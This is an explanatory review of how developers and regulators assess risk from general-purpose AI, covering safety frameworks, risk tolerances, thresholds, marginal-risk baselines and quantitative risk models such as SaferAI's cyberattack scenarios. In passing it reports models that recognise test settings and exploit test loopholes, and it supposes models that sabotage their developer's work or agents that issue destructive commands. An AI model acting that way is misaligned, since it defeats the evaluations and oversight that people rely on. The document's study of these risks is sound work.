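# Risk assessment for general-purpose AI over a model's life: tolerances, forecasts, thresholds, safety cases and monitoring

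## Risk assessment over a model's life

Risk assessment for general-purpose AI means estimating what harm an AI model could do and how likely that harm is, then judging whether the risk is low enough to go ahead. General-purpose AI refers to models and systems that can handle many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer, whereas older AI software usually did one job. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, distinguishes the model from the system around it. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

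A developer, meaning the company that trains a model and decides on its release, has to judge the risk several times. Before training, it decides how large a model to build and how much risk to accept. Training can occupy tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and as abilities appear the developer must decide whether to continue. The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer's own staff may use the model for code or research well before anyone outside the company has access. At release, the developer chooses who gets the model and with what safeguards, such as trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and limits on access. It also chooses whether to offer the model as an online service, which it can change or switch off, or to publish the model's weights (the numbers set by training), which it can never recall. The developer must keep assessing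 the risk after release, because users find new uses for the model and the developer keeps adding tools and further training.

These steps can overlap. OpenAI first previewed GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" only, then opened it to the public on July 9, 2026. The US government had asked for the restriction to allow capability assessments, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter.

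In 2023, developers began to write down how they would make such decisions. The evaluation group METR proposed what became the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the first company policy followed that September. A month later, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) described a similar practice, "responsible capability scaling", in which a company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific mitigations at each, and is prepared to pause if the mitigations are missing. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made promises that the UK government published as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), including one to disclose the thresholds at which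 severe risks would become intolerable. Four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds (abilities at which a model needs stronger safeguards), and eight contain conditions for halting development. Most of this remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law.

### Basic terms

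Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an accident that kills ten people and a one-in-a-million yearly chance of one that kills ten thousand have the same expected toll, 0.01 deaths a year, though many people would consider the second worse. A hazard is anything with the potential to cause harm, however likely that harm is. A tank of chlorine is a hazard, and so is a model that can find flaws in software.

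To get from a hazard to a risk, an assessor needs a threat model, which describes a path to severe harm and names the actor, the steps and the damage. For example, a criminal gang might use the flaw-finding model to break into a hospital's network, leaving the hospital unable to treat patients for days. The assessor can then estimate how likely each step is and identify which steps a safeguard could block.

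Safety engineers distinguish inherent risk, the level before any mitigation, from residual risk, the level after it, and they compare the result with a limit fixed beforehand. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that many AI organisations rely increasingly on marginal risk, the difference a model makes relative to some baseline. This makes sense, because withholding a model achieves little if a web search offers the same help. But companies have used different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models, and a baseline of recent models moves with every release. If ten releases in a row each raise the chance of some attack by a tenth over the release before, no single increase looks alarming, but the chance ends up about 2.6 times where it began. Ziosi and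 colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

Assessors also distinguish a model's capability (what it can do) from its propensity (what it tends to do). Capability matters most when the concern is a malicious user, because the user supplies the intent. Assessors need to know both when the concern is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or uses means that its developer and users did not intend. For example, a model that could sabotage its developer's work but shows no tendency to do so is a different case from one that tries and fails.

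### Why methods from aviation and nuclear power fit badly

In the older safety-critical industries, regulators set numerical limits on risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration wants failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts this to once in 114,155 plane-years. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Engineers check a design against such limits by probabilistic risk assessment. They use event trees to map everything that could follow from a starting event, such as a burst pipe, and fault trees to trace a failure back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. They then use the failure rates of the parts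 to calculate the probability of each branch.

This method is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because safety standards start from a product's intended use and a general-purpose model has no bounded list of uses. Other companies also adapt the model and build it into their own products. Ziosi and colleagues note that most organisations do not systematically list even the misuses they could foresee.

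Training adjusts billions of weights until a model does well on its data. Developers don't specify all the model's abilities in advance, and they discover much of what it has learned only afterwards. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can take in very long inputs. Such a model can work from material it receives in use as well as from what it learned in training, so an assessor who had considered only the dangerous knowledge it picks up in training would have to redo the analysis.

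People who want to misuse a model change their approach when a safeguard stops them, whereas a crack in an aircraft wing spreads at the same rate whatever the inspection rules are. Bengio and colleagues report that attacks on safeguards have become harder but still sometimes succeed. Data on AI failures are also scarce, because developers replace their models quickly and few incidents are entered in any shared record. Airlines, by comparison, can draw on decades of flights.

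Campos and colleagues think the method can still work for AI if expert estimates based on tests replace the missing failure rates. They concede that nobody can yet use such estimates to show rigorously that a given set of safeguards keeps risk below a given limit. A risk figure for AI may therefore look just like one for aviation but rest on much weaker evidence.

Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release became harder during 2025. Models more often distinguished test settings from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests, so testers could miss a dangerous capability. Scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, also did not reliably predict how models behaved in use. In one study they cite, models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice,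 while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. In a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, models with strong benchmark results sometimes gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

Developers have had to act on inconclusive evidence. In 2025, several released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Governments face a similar problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for proof, they may leave society exposed. A United Nations scientific panel reached much the same view in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). However, Yoshua Bengio chairs the safety report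 and co-chairs the UN panel, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

### From a tolerance to monitoring

No single measure is reliable enough on its own, so developers need several that build on one another. Campos and colleagues start from a risk tolerance, which is the likelihood and severity of harm that a developer or society will accept. They suggest that a tolerance could be, for example, a maximum 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

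Developers can't measure that probability directly, so they use threat models to translate it into measurable indicators of danger, such as the score on a set of hacking tasks, and of control, such as how well the company protects its weights against theft. Thresholds on the two are paired, so that if a model reaches a given level of danger, the developer must meet a given level of control. In an example that Campos and colleagues label as fictional, if a model reaches 60 percent on Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, the developer must maintain level 3 on a scale of security for model weights to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent.

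*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of limit, and the example contains both. The 1 percent is a risk threshold, a limit on risk itself, while the 60 percent is a capability threshold, a limit on an ability used as a proxy for risk.

A short formula captures how the pieces depend on each other. Let *c* be the model's capability, *s* the strength of the safeguards, *R*(*c*, *s*) the residual risk and *T* the tolerance. The developer has to keep

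*R*(*c*, *s*) ≤ *T*.

Residual risk rises with capability and falls with stronger safeguards, so a developer's risk tolerance and its model's capability together determine the minimum level of safeguards it needs. Campos and colleagues observe that few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so in practice a developer can mainly vary capability. If it cannot reach the required level of safeguards, they recommend that it pause development until it can.

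The developer can estimate whether a planned model will reach the 60 percent threshold by using a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its size or to the computing power or data used to train it. An evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do, then checks whether it has. The evaluators must try as hard to draw out the model's full ability as a likely attacker would, or the model may cross the threshold unnoticed. The developer uses the results to argue, in a safety case, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Monitoring after release shows whether the assumptions behind that argument still hold, such as an assumption about how often users get past the safeguards in a month.

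An error early in this process carries through to later steps. If a test understates a model's ability, the safety case that relies on it will be wrong too, however careful the argument. The first step, explicitly setting a risk tolerance, is usually missing. Campos and colleagues found no developer that had explicitly set a tolerance of this kind, so each one sets it implicitly through the safeguards it chooses. A year later, Bengio and colleagues found that frameworks still typically contain no explicit quantitative risk threshold.

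### How much to do before the final training run

The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks at every stage including, "as appropriate, before and during training". Belfield (2025) examines that phrase in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* Campos and colleagues go further and put most of the work before the final training run, the full-scale run that follows preliminary experiments and produces the model. In this planning phase, the developer can review the known risks, build threat models, set the tolerance and fix the paired thresholds without a finished model. The developer can also use scaling laws to predict which thresholds the model will cross, and start work on the safeguards the model will then need.

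The developer has to wait until training and the weeks before release to measure the indicators of danger and to run open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for risks that nobody has listed. It repeats the measurements as the computing power used in training grows, and also at fixed intervals, because better tools and prompts can raise a model's ability without further training. After release, the developer keeps measuring and can add signals that only real use provides, such as incidents in its usage logs. By setting a threshold on incidents, it can catch an earlier analysis that was too optimistic.

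They argue for starting early partly because robust protection for a model takes a long time to put in place. A developer that waits for a test to show that a model is dangerous will have the model before it has the protection. The other reason is commercial pressure, since an assessment in the final weeks before a launch could get in the way of launching on time. An aircraft's safety risks begin when it flies, but an AI model can pose risks while still in development, and an assessment timed to the public release comes too late to catch these. Thieves may take the weights, staff may already rely on the model, and Campos and colleagues think developers could lose control of a model during training itself.

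Planning early means planning with less knowledge. Ziosi and colleagues question when a developer can be confident that it knows enough to set objectives, given that findings from later stages keep changing what it knows. Campos and colleagues partly agree. They say developers have to check predictions from scaling laws against measurements, and revise their threat models and thresholds when red teaming turns up a surprise. The objection is strongest for forecasts of particular abilities. It is much weaker for decisions about how much risk to accept or how well to guard the weights, because a company can make those without knowing exactly what its next model will be able to do.

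The published frameworks focus more on later stages than on early ones. METR found that nine of the twelve include commitments on when or how often to run evaluations, typically during training and before and after deployment. The early stages are also the hardest for outsiders to check. Bengio and colleagues point out that people outside a company know little about the models it uses internally. Under the Seoul commitments, signatories may withhold details from the public where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit, but they are expected to share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

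## Setting a risk tolerance

A complete risk tolerance specifies the type and size of harm, its maximum probability, the time period, and whose risk counts. The fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a yearly chance below 1 percent of $500 million in economic damage, covers most of this but doesn't specify whether the 1 percent applies to one model, everything a company offers, or the whole industry. If twenty developers each reached a 1 percent limit, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one such event in a year would be about 18 percent.

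Koessler and colleagues looked at how regulators in several industries handle these details. Aviation counts risk per flight hour, and nuclear power counts it per reactor-year. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest measuring risk over twelve months, which fits the business cycle, though a group might need several years to build a biological weapon, and that harm would fall outside the period. US nuclear regulators assess the risk to individuals within one mile of a plant and to the population within 50 miles. An AI service can contribute to harm anywhere, so its limit may need no geographic boundary. A tolerance also needs to specify which causes of harm count. It could include harm to users and harm by malicious users, but exclude harm to workers whom AI displaces.

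How strict a limit is also depends on how many scenarios it covers. US regulators used to cap the risk from a rocket launch at 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single cap of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same total. If a company split its biological risk into ten scenarios and applied the original limit to each, it would be tolerating ten times as much total risk.

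Regulators usually set separate limits for individual risk, the chance that a given person dies, and societal risk, the chance that many people die in one event. Many limit individual risk to one in a million per year. That limit suits an industrial plant with a few thousand neighbours, but an AI developer can't simply copy it, because a technology that exposed all eight billion people to the same risk would be expected to kill 8,000 of them a year.

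### Forms a tolerance can take

The simplest form is a cap on expected harm. If *H* is the harm in a year and *B* is the budget, the rule is

*E*[*H*] ≤ *B*.

*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continuously, defines risk as expected harm and divides a risk budget among the components of an AI system. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) also uses expected harm, to sort systems into tiers whose safeguards the developer fixes in advance. Expected harm is easy to add up across different dangers, but it treats frequent small accidents and a very rare catastrophe as equal if their expected harm is the same. A budget of ten expected deaths a year would permit a one-in-a-hundred-million yearly chance of killing a billion people.

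A developer more worried about catastrophes can cap the yearly probability of any event above a given size *h*:

*P*(*H* ≥ *h*) ≤ *p*.

The $500 million example takes this form. It is easy to understand, but it ignores everything below *h* and makes no distinction above it, so an attack that costs $501 million counts the same as one that costs $500 billion.

Regulators often get round this with a curve. They plot the number of deaths, *N*, against *F*(*N*), the yearly frequency of events that kill at least that many people, and require the whole plot to stay under a line such as

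*F*(*N*) ≤ *C*/*N*ᵃ.

Here *C* sets the general strictness and *a* sets how much stricter the limit becomes for larger disasters. Suppose the limit allows an accident killing ten or more people once in 1,000 years. It then allows one killing 1,000 or more once in 100,000 years if *a* = 1, but only once in ten million years if *a* = 2. Choosing *a* is therefore an ethical judgment about how much worse it is for a thousand people to die together than in a hundred separate accidents.

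Countries and industries have set very different risk tolerances. A survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found that the acceptable frequency of events killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million per year to one in a hundred billion. The British limit for transporting dangerous substances was at the lenient end, with one in 10,000 unacceptable and one in a million acceptable. The Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels was at the strict end, with one in a billion unacceptable and one in a hundred billion acceptable.

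A fourth form, from British law, doesn't depend on a single number. Under a principle that goes back to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, an operator must make risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. This means reducing risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Regulators usually apply this rule between two numerical limits. The activity can't go ahead if its risk is above the upper limit, whatever the cost of making it safer, and the operator need do nothing more if the risk is below the lower one. The British nuclear figures of one in 10,000 and one in a million are such limits. Critics find ALARP vague and think it can stifle innovation, but it gives operators a reason to keep reducing risk after they have met the upper limit.

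### Risk thresholds or capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues think a limit on risk is more principled than a limit on capability because it concerns the harm itself. A model with dangerous capabilities might still do little damage if the people who would misuse it can't get access or society has improved its defences. A company that sets capability thresholds without estimating risk may also accept far more risk in one area than another without noticing. If it measures hacking and biological risks in expected deaths, it can hold them to the same standard.

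Capability thresholds are easier to assess than risk thresholds. A company can test whether its model completes a task, but to estimate the risk it also has to judge how many people would try to misuse the model, how skilled they are and how well their targets would cope. It has few past incidents on which to base these judgments. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. US nuclear regulators similarly use general safety goals to judge whether plants need new requirements.

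If risk estimates are too unreliable for deciding whether to release a model, a capability threshold derived from them will be unreliable too. Suppose the tolerance is 1 percent a year, and experts' estimates of the risk at some level of capability range from 0.1 to 10 percent. The company could defend setting its threshold at that level, well above it or well below it. Koessler and colleagues partly concede the point, since they want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds but not determine them. They would even let a company keep a capability threshold that seems too lax given its own estimates, if the capability brings substantial benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. A company under commercial pressure could probably cite one of those reasons most of the time.

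The better argument for setting a risk tolerance first is that companies have strong incentives to decide, once they see an estimate, that the risk is acceptable. A limit fixed beforehand makes this harder, but it also gives a company a reason to nudge the estimate downwards. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to estimate separate steps of a scenario, and having regulators check the result. Both remedies require the company to write down its limit and its reasoning, which is useful even when the numbers are rough. Most developers, however, have set capability thresholds without first setting a risk tolerance.

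### What developers have written

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. This framework sets a much lower bar, which includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. An incident that killed 500 people would meet the second definition but not the first. OpenAI says it set the higher bar so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures address lesser harms.

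These definitions give a severity but no probability. A one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-billion chance of killing 5,000 people are both risks of severe harm, and the definition doesn't specify which of them OpenAI would accept. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In the newer document, OpenAI commits to considering the probability of harm, adding safety margins, and not deploying a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, but its rules for accepting risk give no figure for those levels.

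Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is vaguer about the size of the harm. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense, for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and leaves statutory definitions to separate compliance documents. One threshold is more concrete, covering help with novel chemical and biological weapons that could cause events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that catastrophic harm will not become "significantly more likely", but does not say how large an increase is significant.

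Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels as an acceptable risk. If a model reaches a misuse level, the company asks whether its safeguards have brought the remaining risk "to an acceptable level". It considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model, what other public models can do, and how frequent and severe related events have been. The company acknowledges that these assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", and it wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk.

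This resembles the middle band of ALARP, where an operator weighs further safety against its cost, but it lacks ALARP's upper limit, which no cost or benefit can override. Several frameworks include conditions for halting development, but these depend on capabilities and missing safeguards, so they don't specify how much risk the company would tolerate once the safeguards exist.

The lack of numbers also makes changes to a framework hard to interpret. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how developers amend their frameworks, describes a developer that changed its response to a "high" risk rating from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The developer disclosed the change, and the new wording allows deployment only if mitigations reduce the risk to that of a moderate or lower-risk model. Outsiders can't tell whether the developer now accepts more risk or has become more confident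 in its mitigations.

### Absolute and marginal risk

A tolerance can limit absolute risk, meaning the total chance of a harm, or only marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds. For dangers that existed before AI, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer a marginal limit. Criminals attacked hospitals' computers long before chatbots existed, for example, and it would make little sense to hold a developer responsible for attacks that would have happened anyway. They add that the increase should be measured as an absolute amount rather than a percentage, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far more deaths than a 5 percent rise in deaths from sharks.

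Marginal risk is also easier to measure. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that assessors can sometimes compare two situations meaningfully even when they are unsure of the probability in either. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with a baseline, the risk without language models, which it estimates from historical rates and case studies. It notes, however, that no such baseline exists for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system.

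Most of the dispute is about which baseline to use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a world without modern AI systems with one that already includes the most dangerous models available. If the baseline includes the latest models, total risk can climb unnoticed, which is known as the "boiling frog" dynamic. A fixed baseline avoids this because it counts all the risk AI has added since. OpenAI's threshold for helping novices make biological or chemical weapons uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a world with only the best models of 2023.

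Both companies also let their risk tolerance depend on what competitors release. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk and that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and stays more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind reasons that if similarly capable public models have few mitigations, its own release probably adds little risk. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of thirteen organisations with safety frameworks referred to competitors' models in this way, explicitly or implicitly.

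They doubt that a company can do this reliably. It would have to establish what the other model can do, how good that model's safeguards are (which the competitor may keep secret), and whether weakening its own safeguards would leave total risk unchanged. Some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of users, so a second unsafe model adds to them even if the first is just as bad. People might also combine two models to do something neither could do alone. And if several companies have similar clauses, one careless release could lead them all to lower their safeguards at once. Williams and colleagues note that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. European transport regulators do compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be at least as safe as the state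 of the art.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what other developers do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer commits Anthropic to meeting the industry-wide standard alone. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

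That argument has some merit, but any developer can use it. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* criticizes marginal risk as an excuse for taking unacceptable risks. A commenter replied that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be at least a tenth of the total. The post's author answered with a counterexample in which three developers each have an independent 80 percent chance of causing a disaster. The total risk is 99.2 percent, and it falls to 96 percent if one developer stops. Each developer can therefore say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. The arithmetic is right, and it shows why a group can't stay safe if each member considers only its own marginal contribution.

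The moving baseline is especially risky for models with published weights, because the developer cannot undo the release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could make overall risk grow exponentially, and it rejects comparison with a developer's previous open release as a basis for releasing the next. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) is more favourable to marginal analysis, which it uses to decide how much testing a release needs. But it finds that a comparison on release day cannot determine how much harm will follow, because people may later modify the model and weaken its protections.

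Marginal risk is a sensible guide for a company deciding whether an extra safeguard would help, but society can't use it to decide how much total danger from AI to accept. For that, society needs an absolute limit and someone with the authority to hold every developer to it.

### Who should decide, and how benefits count

AI companies currently set their own risk tolerances. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. A review of *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found that it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. General guidance still leaves developers to decide what risk is unacceptable. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett,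 Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to set risk-tolerance thresholds and cites the US standards agency NIST, which recommends stopping development when a system presents unacceptable risk.

Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, rather than the companies. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice for AI as well, because the risks fall on the public. Anthropic similarly thinks third parties should ultimately decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

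Regulators would have trouble setting a risk tolerance alone because they need what developers know about their models' capabilities and use. Developers, in turn, lack the intelligence that governments hold about attackers and society's weak points. Expertise alone is also not enough to settle how much a life is worth or how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. The US nuclear regulator consulted the public on its safety goals, and some researchers have proposed panels of affected groups for AI. Koessler and colleagues want companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds in the meantime.

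Whoever sets the limit has to decide how to count benefits. Regulators have looked at the risks people accept in ordinary life, such as driving, or at the risks of comparable industries, as when the US nuclear regulator compared nuclear power with coal. Most seem to have copied limits from elsewhere, and few have done a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Shipping regulators are an exception. They calculated how much benefit society receives from aviation for each death it risks, measuring benefit by company revenues, and applied the same ratio to ships. This method would work badly for AI, because revenues may leave out much of the value of a scientific advance. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high or harms are hard to quantify.

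It also matters when a regulator or company considers benefits. Koessler and colleagues propose that larger benefits can justify a higher risk limit, but that the limit be set before the risk of the particular model is estimated. Developers tend to weigh benefits later. Anthropic's risk reports are meant to explain whether the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks. Google DeepMind may accept weaker security than it recommends if it judges that the benefits of openly releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks. Weighing benefits later lets a company consider what it has learned about the model, but it also gives a company that wants to release the model another way to justify doing so.

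### Why companies avoid numbers

The most common reason for avoiding a numerical tolerance is that nobody can estimate the risk well enough to compare the two. Google DeepMind describes the science of AI risk assessment as still developing, and Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that a single score can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision.

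These are good reasons to distrust an estimate, but weaker reasons not to state a limit. A company can decide what probability of disaster it will accept even if it is unsure of the actual probability. If its estimates span a wide range, it can require the upper end to stay below the limit, or leave a safety margin. Engineers infer whether a new aircraft meets the aviation standard from the failure rates of its parts, rather than waiting a billion flight hours to find out, though AI developers have no evidence as firm as that.

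Publishing a number is also uncomfortable. A company that wrote down a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of killing thousands of people would have to defend it to the people at risk, some of whom would reject any figure above zero. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already choose a tolerance implicitly whenever they release a model. They argue that because agreeing on a number is difficult, the discussion should begin early, while there is still enough time for it.

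## Estimating risk from attack and accident scenarios

A company or regulator that has set a risk tolerance needs an estimate of risk to compare with it. Records of AI incidents are sparse, so assessors choose a scenario, split it into steps, and estimate how often someone will attempt it, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage a success would do. They calculate the risk for a world without the AI model and for a world with it, and the difference is the model's marginal risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into scenario building, which produces a threat model, and risk estimation, which quantifies it. Assessors call the resulting calculation a risk model.

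For a single kind of attack, the yearly risk is

*R* = *N* × *F* × *P* × *D*.

Here *N* is the number of people or groups who attempt the attack, *F* is the number of attempts each makes in a year, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *D* is the average damage from a success. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* keeps *N* and *F* separate because an AI model can affect them differently. The model might raise *N* by attracting people who would never have tried before, or raise *F* by letting existing criminals work faster.

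If an attacker has to complete several steps, *P* is the product of the probabilities of the steps:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

Each *p* is the chance of completing that step given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose ten groups each attempt some attack twice a year, making 20 attempts a year. The attack has four steps, and the chances of completing them are 20, 10, 10 and 50 percent. Multiplying these gives each attempt a 0.1 percent chance of success, so we would expect 0.02 successes a year, or one every 50 years.

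Suppose the tolerance is 0.01 extra successes a year. The total may then rise from 0.02 to 0.03, so the chance of success per attempt may rise from 0.1 to 0.15 percent.

A new AI model doubles the attackers' chances at each of the two 10 percent steps. This quadruples the chance of success to 0.4 percent and raises the expected number of successes to 0.08 a year. The model adds 0.06, six times the tolerance, so safeguards must remove 0.05, or about 83 percent of the increase. If the safeguards work by denying attackers the model's help, and attackers without that help do no better than before, the safeguards must deny it to about five attackers in six.

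The answer also depends on the number of attempts. There could be 40 a year instead of 20 because the assessor undercounted the attackers, or because the model attracts new ones.

| Case | Attempts without and with the model | Successes without and with the model | Added by the model | Share of added risk that safeguards must remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 20 and 20 | 0.02 and 0.08 | 0.06 | 83% |
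| Attackers undercounted | 40 and 40 | 0.04 and 0.16 | 0.12 | 92% |
| Model attracts attackers | 20 and 40 | 0.02 and 0.16 | 0.14 | 93% |

Going from 83 to 92 percent cuts the share of the added risk that the safeguards can let through by about half, from 17 to 8 percent. If the model attracts 20 more attempts a year, those attempts alone would add 0.02 successes, which would exceed the tolerance even if the model gave no useful help with any step.

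### Event trees, expert judgement and Bayesian networks

An accident scenario starts with a failure rather than an attacker, and an event tree is a natural way to lay it out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI agent working on a company's servers issues a destructive command five times a year. An automated check misses 10 percent of these commands, a human reviewer misses 20 percent of those the check missed, and the backups fail 5 percent of the time. The tree splits in two at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. The branch where all three fail has an expected frequency of 5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.005 a year, or one serious loss every 200 years. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to a US study of reactor safety in 1975.

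AI assessors lack long failure records, so they depend largely on expert judgement, which they try to make more rigorous through structured elicitation. SaferAI, the research organisation that developed the *Methodology*, uses a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first works alone and gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a percentage confidence that the true value lies within the range. The experts then discuss their reasons and answer again, and the assessors combine the second answers. IDEA is a variant of the Delphi method, in which a panel revises its estimates over several rounds.

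A cause that affects several steps is hard to represent in a tree. SaferAI therefore puts its trees inside a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. The top node is the AI model's score on a benchmark, so a higher score can change the attackers' chances at many steps. The network can also include alternative ways to complete a step. If two independent ways have 30 and 20 percent chances of working, the chance that at least one works is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.44, or 44 percent.

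SaferAI uses Monte Carlo simulation to carry the experts' uncertainty through to the final figure. A computer draws a value for each quantity from an expert's range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible totals. The values behind each total all come from the same expert, so that an expert's pessimism about the early steps is combined with that expert's pessimism about the later ones.

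### SaferAI's models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

SaferAI published its first full application of the method in December 2025. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. SaferAI's lists of attackers, targets and types of attack allow 560 combinations, and the researchers favoured those that were realistic, had been common in the past, and seemed likely to change with AI.

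SaferAI used data published by police, governments and security companies to estimate the baseline without AI, and an outside expert reviewed each scenario. To test how closely one reviewer was reading, SaferAI falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them, and the reviewer objected to all three.

Working out what an AI model's test scores imply about real attacks was harder. Murray and colleagues used the benchmarks Cybench, which has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked about five from each benchmark. They then asked experts to estimate each factor in a scenario if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The scenario of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies had ten factors, so each expert had to make 50 estimates per round.

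SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, but only nine agreed to take part, and they had time for only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI simulated experts by prompting five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as different kinds of security specialist. A human expert checked their answers for implausible values. Larger panels are possible when the questions are broader. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, but they estimated the severity of whole categories of harm rather than the steps of an attack.

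Murray and colleagues calculated the risk for the best models in October 2025, which solved about 55 percent of Cybench and 12.5 percent of BountyBench, and for a hypothetical model that could solve everything in both. With the October 2025 models, risk was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and the risk from phishing by amateurs increased the most. With the hypothetical model, the estimates were significantly higher still. The researchers found no consistent tendency for AI to help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse. The main source of the increase varied between scenarios but was never the number of attempts per attacker.

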